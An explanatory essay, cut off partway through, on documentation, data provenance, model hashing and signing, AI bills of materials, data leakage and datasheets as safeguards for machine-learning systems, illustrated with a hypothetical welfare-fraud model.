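# Documentation, data provenance and ethics review as safeguards for machine-learning systems

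## What process safeguards are and what they can be evidence of

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program works out from examples how to turn an input into an output, instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use the resulting models to score and sort cases. With many of these models nobody can follow the route from a particular input to a particular output. Organisations that rely on them anyway tend to put safeguards around the model. They keep records of the code and the training, trace and inspect the data, write structured summaries of what the model is for, and ask people outside the team whether the project should go ahead. These are process safeguards: measures that govern how people build, approve and use a model. (They often go by the name "non-technical safeguards", though several of them take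 a good deal of technical work.)

### Rules, training and the black box

Suppose a city's welfare office receives 10,000 benefit applications a year and can investigate only some of them. An official could write rules for choosing which ones, such as investigating an application when the declared rent exceeds the declared income or when a bank statement is missing. Anyone can read such rules, apply them by hand and object to one of them.

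The other way is to train a model, as the city of Amsterdam did for its own welfare applications. The office collects old applications together with what investigators found in each. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average error between its scores and the old findings as small as possible. The trained model scores new applications, and those above a threshold go to an investigator. People choose the old cases, the details the model may use, the measure of error and the threshold, but they do not choose the criteria. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documentation from a non-profit coalition, attributes the opacity of modern models to this, since they encode correlations that no developer specified.

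Such a model is usually called a "black box". *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the UK Parliament from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POSTnote 633), describes two senses of the term. In the first, the model is too complex to follow. The welfare office might train a deep neural network, which passes each application through many layers of simple processing units. Its staff could look at every number in the network and still be unable to state why one application scored high. In the second, somebody keeps the workings secret. The office might buy its scores from a company that treats the formula as a trade secret, though the formula could be a table of points that fits on a page. Both senses apply if the office buys a neural network from a secretive vendor. The difference matters in practice because a contract or a court order can end secrecy but can't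 make a neural network simple.

The office does not have to use an opaque model. In *Beyond Explainability*, a 2018 guide from the software company Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, Burt, Shirrell and colleagues attribute much of a model's opacity to a human decision about which type of model to use. They recommend that teams record from the start how much accuracy they gained and how much explainability they gave up. Experts disagree about whether this trade-off always exists. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that some think simpler methods could replace complex ones in many cases, while others expect a loss of capability. It also cites advice from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute to prefer interpretable methods where possible, especially when a decision seriously affects a person, as a decision to investigate someone for benefit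 fraud surely does.

### The safeguards in working order

POSTnote 633 describes two kinds of remedy, technical methods and "wider accountability tools". The technical methods are models simple enough for people to understand and tools that probe a complex model after training. These tools produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of why the model gave an output, generated afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. The wider accountability tools include detailed records of the programming, the training data and the decisions made during development, so that people can trace a bad outcome to its source. They also include fact sheets for models and datasets, impact assessments, audits with or without certification, and principles and standards.

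In the welfare office, the work would run roughly as follows. While the team writes code and trains the model, it records versions, settings and decisions. It also establishes the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who changed them and how. The team records this in a datasheet, a structured document on how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. Someone then audits the data directly rather than just reading the datasheet. After testing, the team writes a model card covering the model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. People outside the team then conduct an ethics review, judging whether the project may go ahead and on what conditions. They often use an impact assessment, which sets out whom the system could harm. Once the model is in use, caseworkers may get an explanation with each score. Someone also has to check that the documentation still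 matches the system in use.

An impact assessment should be done before deployment, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that organisations can also continue one afterwards as a means of monitoring. The timing of documentation is less flexible. The Partnership on AI warns that a team that writes its records after the fact may find some of the information irretrievably lost. Its guide treats documentation as both an artefact and a process, on the view that having to answer the questions makes a team think about steps it might otherwise skip. That second benefit is real but hard to check afterwards, since a form filled in thoughtfully can look the same as one filled in carelessly.

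Principles are the weakest item on the list. POSTnote 633 cites a 2019 count of 84 published sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, along with complaints that the existing frameworks lack specific actions. A commitment to fairness gives an inspector nothing to check, unlike a dated record of which applications went into the training set.

### Four claims

Anyone who has to approve the welfare model, or judge later whether others did their work, needs to know exactly which claims a document supports. There are four possible claims, and each gives more information than the one before about what happens to an applicant.

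1. **Someone took the step.** The office holds a datasheet dated March and the minutes of a review meeting.
2. **The record is true.** The datasheet gives the source as all applications from 2019 to 2022, and the files used in training really are those applications.
3. **The model behaved in a certain way on a test.** On 10,000 old applications that the team kept out of training, it flagged 80% of the wrongful ones and 10% of the sound ones.
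4. **The deployed system behaves that way now.** The deployed system is the model together with its software, its users and its live inputs. This month's applicants, and the caseworkers who read the scores, meet the same error rates as the test did.

The gap between the last two is easy to underestimate. If 5% of the applications in the invented test above were wrongful, the model flags 400 of the 500 wrongful applications and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones, so about 30% of its flags are right. If only 2% of 10,000 live applications are wrongful, the same error rates produce flags on 160 wrongful applications and 980 sound ones, so 14% of the flags are right. Investigators then open about six sound files for every wrongful one, compared with fewer than two and a half in the test. The model has not changed, and every sentence in the model card is still accurate. In practice the error rates are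 likely to change too, because live data drift away from the training data, which is why Burt and colleagues want teams to monitor inputs and outputs for as long as a model runs.

Some of these claims can be checked independently of the others. A journalist who has collected enough of a live system's decisions can measure how it treats people without seeing any internal records. Test results, however, depend heavily on accurate records. If some of those 10,000 applications had slipped into the training data, the 80% figure would partly reflect memorization, and only an accurate record of what the team held out can exclude that possibility.

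The table sets out how far each kind of safeguard reaches.

| Safeguard | Someone took the step | The record is true | Behaviour on a test | Behaviour now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document (training log, datasheet, model card) | Yes | Not by itself; someone must compare it with the files | Reports a result, as reliable as the record | No |
| Data audit | Yes | Yes, for statements about the data | Clues to likely errors, no measurement | Live inputs only, if auditors repeat it |
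| Review | Yes | Only if reviewers open the files | Reviewers can demand a test | Reviewers can make monitoring a condition |
| Post-hoc explanation | No | Can cast doubt on a statement about which inputs matter | Clues about the outputs it covers | Clues about the outputs it covers |

No entry in the two right-hand columns is an unqualified yes. Only running the model and counting its errors can support a claim about its behaviour. The four safeguards can report such a count, prompt someone to make one, or help to interpret it. Explanations concern actual outputs, but they are not enough either, because a simplified stand-in for a complex model may capture only part of what the model does. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology warns that an oversimplified explanation can give users a false sense of understanding and lead them to over-rely on the system.

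### Kroll's case for disclosing the judgements

Even if the office cannot explain its individual scores, it can still disclose why it considered the tool fit for its purpose. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that people who call a system inscrutable should examine the decisions of its owners instead of its inner workings. Somebody judged the tool adequate, and their reasons can be examined however complicated the mathematics is. Kroll therefore argues that policy should require institutions to formalise and publish the "assumptions, choices, and adequacy determinations" behind a system, rather than an explanation of each thing it does.

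The welfare office would therefore have to explain who decided what the model should achieve, which alternatives those people considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets their requirements in practice. Publishing the source code would not answer any of these questions, and Kroll holds that disclosing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Safety-critical engineering is the example to follow. Its developers present an aircraft system together with an assurance case, a document meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

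Kroll argues against relying on explanations because they can accompany wrong answers as well as right ones. If the model wrongly flags an applicant, the explanation ("high rent relative to income, recent change of address") may sound as sensible as one for a correct flag, and people already tend to believe machines. An explanation also describes the model, which may itself describe the world poorly. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to associate good clothes with creditworthiness. The correlation may be strong, and an explanation could describe it accurately, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and the model should fail a proper validation. Explanations of individual decisions also do not show how a system treats a whole group.

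A sound process can produce a bad model because reviewers approve the model's purpose, data and method, while its behaviour comes from training. A reviewer who approves hand-written rules, by contrast, has approved most of the system's behaviour. An adequacy determination for a trained model records what competent people believed about it, and they may have been wrong in good faith.

One of Kroll's own examples shows how this can happen. COMPAS is a score that US courts use in bail decisions, and the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll explains the gap as a mathematical consequence of different arrest rates by race and a design requirement that a score should correspond to risk equally well for everyone. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 are later re-arrested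 in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who are later re-arrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 400 people in the first group, 160 of them wrongly, which is 27% of the 600 who are not re-arrested. In the second group it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 800 who are not re-arrested. The requirement is reasonable, and a team could document it honestly and an ethics committee could well approve it without discovering the disparity, which outsiders found by counting outcomes.

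Kroll concedes much of this. Even carefully designed systems can miss important facts about the world, so their owners must measure inputs, outputs and outcomes as well as design. Information about the design also tends not to reach the people who need it for review. The argument still gives a good account of what to disclose and whom to hold responsible. It is weaker as a reply to worries about opacity, because knowing why an office trusted its model is different from knowing what the model does. Even on responsibility the argument is incomplete, as Kroll points out, since a mistake alone does not prove malpractice and what would count as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored".

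### The banking precedent

US bank regulators addressed a version of this problem in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It attributed model risk mainly to fundamental errors in models and to people misusing models or misunderstanding their limits. The guidance called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Staff with no stake in the result were to do most of the validation, and banks were to review every model at least once a year. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operated.

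The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's counterpart the same day. The new guidance is less strict. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that produce content or take actions) but covers other AI models, which would include a fraud score like the welfare office's if a bank ran one. In November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners to cover the excluded systems, under the name "Super Intelligence". According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super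 Intelligence* (2026), that framework creates no new expectations for banks.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the new letter, keeps the core of the 2011 method, which fits the four claims quite closely. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining and documenting the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, which tests whether the steps happened and whether the records are reliable. They compare the model's outputs with what later happened, which gives evidence of its behaviour over the period they examine. They also keep monitoring, because customers, products and markets change. Where a vendor withholds its code and data, the bank still has to understand the product's design and track its results. The agencies also explicitly accept the objection to Kroll, stating that "material model risk can remain" even after sound modelling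 and rigorous validation.

Burt and colleagues extended the banking scheme to machine learning in general. In their version, data owners and data scientists document a project's objectives and assumptions, separate validators and legal staff review that work, and another group audits the model at least every six months. They state that no one can ever certify a model as free from risk. Besides paperwork, their checklist therefore covers whether the team can rebuild the model as it is now and as it was on the day of deployment, and whether the auditors have the authority to pull it from use.

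## Recording the code and the training run

A team that wants to rebuild its model as it stood on the day of deployment needs more than the code. A trained model comes from code, data, settings and random numbers, and losing any one of them usually means losing the way back to the same model. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, and Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, both publish lists of what to save. Put together and applied to the welfare office, they come to roughly this, in the order in which the work produces it:

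1. The code version. Version-control software such as Git gives every saved state of the code an identifier, called a commit. The team notes the commit for the code that prepares the data and runs the tests, as well as for the training code.
2. The software environment, meaning the versions of the programming language and every library, the operating system and the type of processor. The same code can give different numbers after a library update.
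3. The settings that people choose before training, often called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a neural network.
4. The random seeds. Many learning algorithms start from random internal numbers and read the cases in random order. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence.
5. The data splits. The team needs the actual list of cases it used for training, for comparing versions and for the final test, because "80% training, 20% test" fits an enormous number of different divisions. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues divide clinical notes by patient, so that no patient appears on both sides. The welfare office would divide by household for the same reason.
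6. Every transformation of the data, in order, with a name and a date: which rows someone deleted, how they filled in missing values, how they rescaled amounts. Vonderhaar and colleagues point out that popular tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases handle dataset versions and settings but not these steps, so the team has to log them separately.
7. The discarded runs, with the settings, seed and score of each.
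8. The hash of the resulting model, a short fingerprint of the file.

Discarded runs are easy to leave out of the record, since nobody plans to use a failed model again, but their absence can hide an inflated score. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation in experiments on a collection of 2,047 datasets. The experiments used AUC, which for the welfare model would be the chance that a random wrongful application gets a higher score than a random sound one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Training with ten seeds and reporting only the best raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040. The seed effect is pure luck and vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 cases, but the median dataset had only 1,900. A reviewer who knows that a score was the best of ten can discount it or ask for a fresh test.

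### Hashes and version binding

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, any change to the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. A 64-character hash can therefore identify a model file of many gigabytes.

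Version binding uses hashes to tie a document to the thing it describes. In March the welfare office computes the hash of its model file and prints it in the model card, next to the commit and the hashes of the training and test data. In September an inspector copies the model file from the server that scores live applications, runs SHA-256 on it and compares the result with the hash in the card. If they match, the card describes the file in use. If they differ, somebody has changed or replaced the file, and the inspector can't assume that anything in the card still applies. The inspector has to use the file from the live server because checking the team's archived copy wouldn't show whether the server runs the same file.

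A hash covers only the files that went into it. If the office keeps the score at which it investigates people in a separate settings file and then lowers it, the model's hash stays the same while many more applicants come under investigation. Hashing the settings and the data-preparation code too solves this problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a framework that combines the hashes of data, scripts, settings and model into one top-level hash, which changes if any of them does. Even then, a match doesn't show that the document is accurate, because the card could list the wrong error rate alongside the correct hash.

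The inspector also needs access to the file. A customer who sends inputs to a vendor's server and gets scores back does not have the file and so cannot hash it. Sharif proposes in a draft internet standard that the server sign each output together with the model version that produced it. According to the draft, no production system does this yet.

### Model signing

Anyone who can swap the model file may also be able to swap the hash printed in the card. A digital signature makes such a swap detectable. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Models often consist of many files, so Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer then signs.

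In April 2025, Google released the first stable library for model signing with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). In June, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification and called it ready for adoption (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA had been signing all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

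A signature offers protection only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes an automatic check after a server downloads a model and before the server starts using it. Its "warn" mode reports a failed check but starts the model anyway. The paper allows this mode only as a temporary state for existing systems and says it doesn't guarantee integrity, so an auditor should ask which mode is on.

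A valid signature does not mean that the model is safe, since a developer can sign a bad one. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that inspection cannot replace a chain of custody because malicious code in a model can be detected only when the model runs, not by looking at its weights (the internal numbers set during training).

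Many people run compressed language models that the original developer never signed. Somebody, usually a third party, has rounded the weights, often to about four bits each, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, and to link the compressed file to them, an outsider has to repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that qualified, none recorded enough information for this check, and only 19 stated which release of the compression software the publisher had used.

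Four repositories disclosed their inputs, but Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. They then added one or two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the recipe for compressing each part of the network. With these, seven of eight files matched bit for bit.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an organisation can search its lists to see which of its systems contain that library. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX (the international standard ISO/IEC 5962:2021) and CycloneDX (ECMA-424) as the widely adopted formats. Both now have fields for models and datasets, and a list that uses these fields is called an AI bill of materials.

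In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such lists, in seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The entry for a model includes its name, version, producer, known limitations, training properties and hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The author of the list also signs it. A list with all these elements would bind its contents to a particular model file in the way described above.

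The elements are voluntary, though, and if a producer gives no version for a model, the list's author should mark the version as unknown under the guidance. They supplement the elements for ordinary software, which the US agency CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes the G7 document as calling a list "not sufficient" by itself, and reports that the G7 wants organisations to connect the list to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

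Adoption is low. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness and immature tools, and adds that the competing formats are sometimes incompatible. It also notes that mainstream training platforms such as Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker generate no cryptographic evidence while a model trains. A developer can therefore fill in the list from memory afterwards, and readers have to trust that it is accurate.

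### What a successful re-run establishes

Complete records let someone else repeat the work. Vonderhaar and colleagues did this on a very small scale. They saved the data and cleaning steps behind a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, then followed the steps in Excel and got the same line. Such a match shows that the result came from the recorded procedure and rules out invented figures, undisclosed manual edits and a mix-up between versions.

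A successful re-run does not establish that the result is right. On the Princeton University web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that code with a bug gives the same result when re-run, because the bug runs again too. They prefer to call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

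Re-running the training also does not show what the model learned. The welfare office's training code might be 200 lines that load a table and adjust numbers until the error stops falling, and the same lines could be used to predict house prices. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, lists the limited meaning of source code as one reason that documentation standards for ordinary software suit machine learning poorly. The straight-line model was an exception because anyone can work out its predictions by hand. For a black-box classifier, Vonderhaar and colleagues acknowledged that they could no longer simulate the model's behaviour directly from the saved records.

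For the largest models, an exact re-run is often impractical anyway. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Large training runs spread their sums over thousands of processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow into a different model. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and a change of hardware may undo it. The compressed files that Liu and Tsai studied involved no training, yet they came out differently because of a single compiler setting.

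Few auditors could afford to repeat a large training run to check its log. If a run used 10,000 processors for 60 days at $2 per processor-hour, repeating it would take 14.4 million processor-hours and cost $28.8 million.

An auditor might instead repeat a short stretch of training from a saved intermediate copy and accept a close match, but this leaves room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests on compressed files, random edits to up to 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical checks missed a targeted edit entirely. These difficulties don't excuse the welfare office, whose model could probably be retrained in minutes.

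### Data leakage

Data leakage is probably the most common reason that a reproducible result is wrong. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship doesn't exist where the model will be used, so test scores are usually too high.

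The simplest case is a test that contains training items. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 items also appear in the training data, and the model has memorised them and answers them all correctly. It gets 70% of the other 800 right, which is its true accuracy. Its overall score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, and re-running the code gives 76% again. A reviewer who has the lists of training and test items can find the overlap and calculate the true accuracy: (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 70%.

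An increase of roughly that size is realistic. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it considered on the security uses of language models. It also tested the effect of leakage on models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Adding 20% of the test set to their training data raised the F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.08 to 0.11.

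Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. The first group covers failures to separate training data from test data, such as duplicates that appear in both. The second covers inputs that the model should not have, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The third covers test data that do not represent the cases of interest, for instance because they are older than the training data.

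Their 2023 survey gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers. The latest update, from May 2024, lists 41 papers reporting such errors in 30 fields, with 648 papers affected. These counts can't be turned into a rate, because the survey collected reviews that had found errors instead of sampling the literature. They are more likely too low than too high, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the same researchers, suggests that they are "a vast underestimate".

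Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked four studies that had reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and after correction the complex models did not do substantively better. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers alone. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, a step that a log of transformations would record. Roth found that preparing training and test data together generally inflates the AUC by no more than 0.005 on benchmark data, so an error that barely affects one project can invalidate the results of another.

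Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" to make such errors visible. Researchers must answer 21 questions, arguing that each type of leakage is absent. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that researchers can still answer falsely, and that others can check the answers only if they can re-run the analysis. So although re-running an analysis can't show that its result is correct, it is often necessary for checking the result.

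Even a published warning may not stop developers from misusing a test set. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests for models that answer questions about pathology slides. The developers of one model, SlideChat, had disclosed that a test set overlapped with their training data and had built a filtered version. Developers of later models still presented scores on the unfiltered set as results on new material, although every case in it overlapped with training data.

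### How documents drift from the code

The records above are accurate when someone makes them, but they can go out of date. Suppose the welfare office finishes its model card in March, changes the rule for missing values in April and retrains the model in May. Unless someone updates the card, it will still describe the March model. Nirujan and colleagues call this "code–document drift". It happens quickly when people write the documents by hand after development.

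A hash gives a partial defence. The office can set up its release software to refuse any model whose hash does not appear in an approved card. Nirujan and colleagues describe several systems that block a release when required evidence is missing. But a developer in a hurry can paste the new hash into the card without updating the text.

Their review covers 44 studies of responsible AI in production and finds a wide gap between proposals and practice. In one study of 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers logged training metrics and system performance but rarely fairness measures or results for subgroups. Another, of 53,925 repositories, found that developers take up lightweight tools for tracking experiments far more readily than tools for checking a model after deployment. Companies under regulation may behave differently from open-source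 developers. It is also uncertain which studies belong in the review, because when two authors judged the full texts for inclusion, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the evidence on DocML, one of the tools the review covers, fits its finding that many studies offer prototypes and few test them in realistic production settings.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML to get developers to document while they work. It adds a panel to the notebook where data scientists write and run code. The panel shows the sections of a model card with prompts and examples, warns about empty sections, and links each section to the code it describes. The researchers gave 16 people, eight of whom had DocML, a notebook with a poor model card and two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In each task, participants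 had to choose or build a model and update the card. The researchers did not tell them that the card contradicted the code in three places (the library, the settings and the description of the data).

Without DocML, two people fixed two of the contradictions and six fixed one, for a total of 10 corrections out of a possible 24. With it, one person fixed two and seven fixed one, for a total of 9 out of 24. Because of a technical fault, the person in the DocML group who fixed two could not open the tool until the end of the second task.

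DocML did change what people wrote about. Three of the eight people in the DocML group added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, though one of the three was the person with the fault. Nobody in the other group added any. Seven people in the DocML group used the links to find the relevant code, while most of the other group scrolled through the notebook. The tool also kept the model card consistent with the notes inside the notebook, which most people without it failed to do.

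Nirujan and colleagues suggest that tools of this kind may limit how far code and documents diverge. The study measured this directly only with the planted contradictions, and those results do not support the suggestion. But the test was weak, because it involved only 16 people in hour-long sessions and some were still learning the tool. Bhat and colleagues expect the benefit to come over months of maintenance, which they did not observe.

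## Tracing where the training data came from

A matching hash shows which file the welfare office trained its model on, but not where the rows came from, whether the people in them agreed to this use, or who decided which rows to leave out. The office can find this out fairly easily for the fraud model, because it collected the applications itself. But suppose it also wants software that summarises the letters people attach to their applications, so it fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model on a ready-made collection of texts from Hugging Face. Such a collection can contain hundreds of smaller datasets that other people copied, filtered and renamed before the office downloaded them.

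### A register of sources

The office can keep a register with one entry per source and fill it in as the data arrive:

1. List every source, including each dataset inside a collection and any existing model that the team starts from.
2. Record how and when somebody obtained the data and, separately, when the data originated. A download from this March may consist of news articles from 2009.
3. Record the licence and keep a copy of its text. For data about people, also record whether they received notice, what exactly they agreed to and how they can withdraw.
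4. Record what the team filtered out, by what rule, and who attached the labels. In the fraud data the labels are investigators' findings, so the entry should state how investigators chose which files to open.
5. Trace every copied or repackaged dataset to its original.
6. Mark any text that another model wrote, with the name of that model and its terms of use.

The entries for filtering should include reasons. For example, if the office replaced each missing rent with the most common rent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would have the team record why it chose that value, why it didn't delete the rows, and what the filled-in cells mean. Otherwise the next user has to work this out from the processing history.

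Tracing copies probably takes the most work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure designed with legal experts. An annotator first collects every licence that GitHub, Hugging Face, the academic paper and other sites give for a dataset. The annotator then looks for a licence that the creators attached to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and accepts a label on Hugging Face only if the creators uploaded it themselves. If the annotator finds no such licence, the entry is "unspecified". Otherwise the annotator records whether the licence allows commercial use, whether users must credit the source, and whether they must release derived datasets under the same terms. If a dataset has several licences, the annotator records the strictest answer to each question. For example, a dataset with one licence that bars commercial use and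 another that requires credit is recorded as non-commercial, with credit required.

Mahari and colleagues applied this procedure to 44 widely used collections, which contained 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning language models. Hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% belonged in a different category of permitted use, and the site's label was often more permissive than the licence the creators had chosen. Tracing reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from over 72% to 30%. For the remaining 30%, a team like the welfare office's would have to write to the creators or leave the data out.

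These figures date from 2023, and the researchers chose popular collections, so the rates may differ today or in other collections. Mahari and colleagues also recorded only what creators reported about their own rights. Even a correctly traced licence may give users less permission than it appears to, because someone who assembled a dataset from other people's web pages may have no rights to license.

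Text generated by other models can also carry restrictions on its use. WizardCoder, a programming model, was licensed for commercial use, but its developers had trained it on OpenAI model output that they were not allowed to use commercially. Anyone who checked only WizardCoder's licence would have missed this restriction.

### The sections of a datasheet

A register suits the team that builds the model, but someone who wants to reuse the data needs a document that explains the whole dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes one modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The datasheet's seven sections follow a dataset from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. The dataset's creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer each section's questions at the relevant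 stage.

Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections in the final version. On the advice of lawyers, they also asked for facts instead of legal judgements. For example, a team has to state whether people consented and in what words, but not whether it complied with privacy law.

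BookCorpus is a good worked example because its datasheet came late. It is a collection of free, self-published books that helped to train Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. Its creators published a short description and six statistics. Years later, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered the full set of datasheet questions in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. The table gives a shortened version of their answers.

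| Section | Typical question | Answer for BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid? | To train a model that matches film dialogue with sentences in books; funders included Google, Samsung and the US Office of Naval Research |
| Composition | What does it contain, and what is missing or wrong? | 11,038 text files but only 7,185 different books; 98 empty files; some authors' email addresses |
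| Collection | How did the data arrive, and did people consent? | Free books of at least 20,000 words from the website Smashwords; no consent from authors; no mention of an ethics review |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change? | No statement; the genre labels come from Smashwords |
| Uses | What is it good for, and what should nobody use it for? | Language models; not a significant source of non-fiction |
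| Distribution | How can others get it, and on what terms? | Formerly from the creators' website; replicas exist |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors? | No corrections; other people maintain a replica |

The creators' word and file counts were accurate but did not reveal that many books were duplicated. Bandy and Vincent counted exactly the published total of 984,846,357 words. They also found exactly 11,038 book files, after setting aside two files that joined whole genres together. They discovered the duplicates only when they compared the files with one another. In all, 2,930 books appeared more than once, and six of them appeared five times.

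Many books also carried copyright notices. One notice, which told readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy, appeared 788 times. Others forbade redistribution. When told about the dataset, one author replied that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

By 2021, some questions about the dataset could no longer be answered. Its creators had withdrawn it, and Bandy and Vincent could get the files only through a security hole in the website, which they reported. The individual books contained over 170 million fewer words than a second version that lists the same text sentence by sentence. Empty files explain part of the difference, but nobody could explain the rest.

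Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains, so the welfare office still needs its register.

Most public datasets are thinly documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined dataset cards on Hugging Face, which are similar to datasheets but shorter. In March 2023 the site hosted 24,065 datasets, and 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a card with any text in it, though those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had some text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%.

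Yang and colleagues measured completion by searching for section headings with text beneath them, so their completion rates don't show whether the text was accurate. Documentation inside companies may be no better. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, whose approach to documenting data was largely ad hoc. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes preventing this by requiring a datasheet for every training dataset an organisation admits to its registry.

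### Boyd's experiment

Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would help people avoid harmful uses of data. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested part of this by examining whether engineers who get a datasheet are more likely to notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data.

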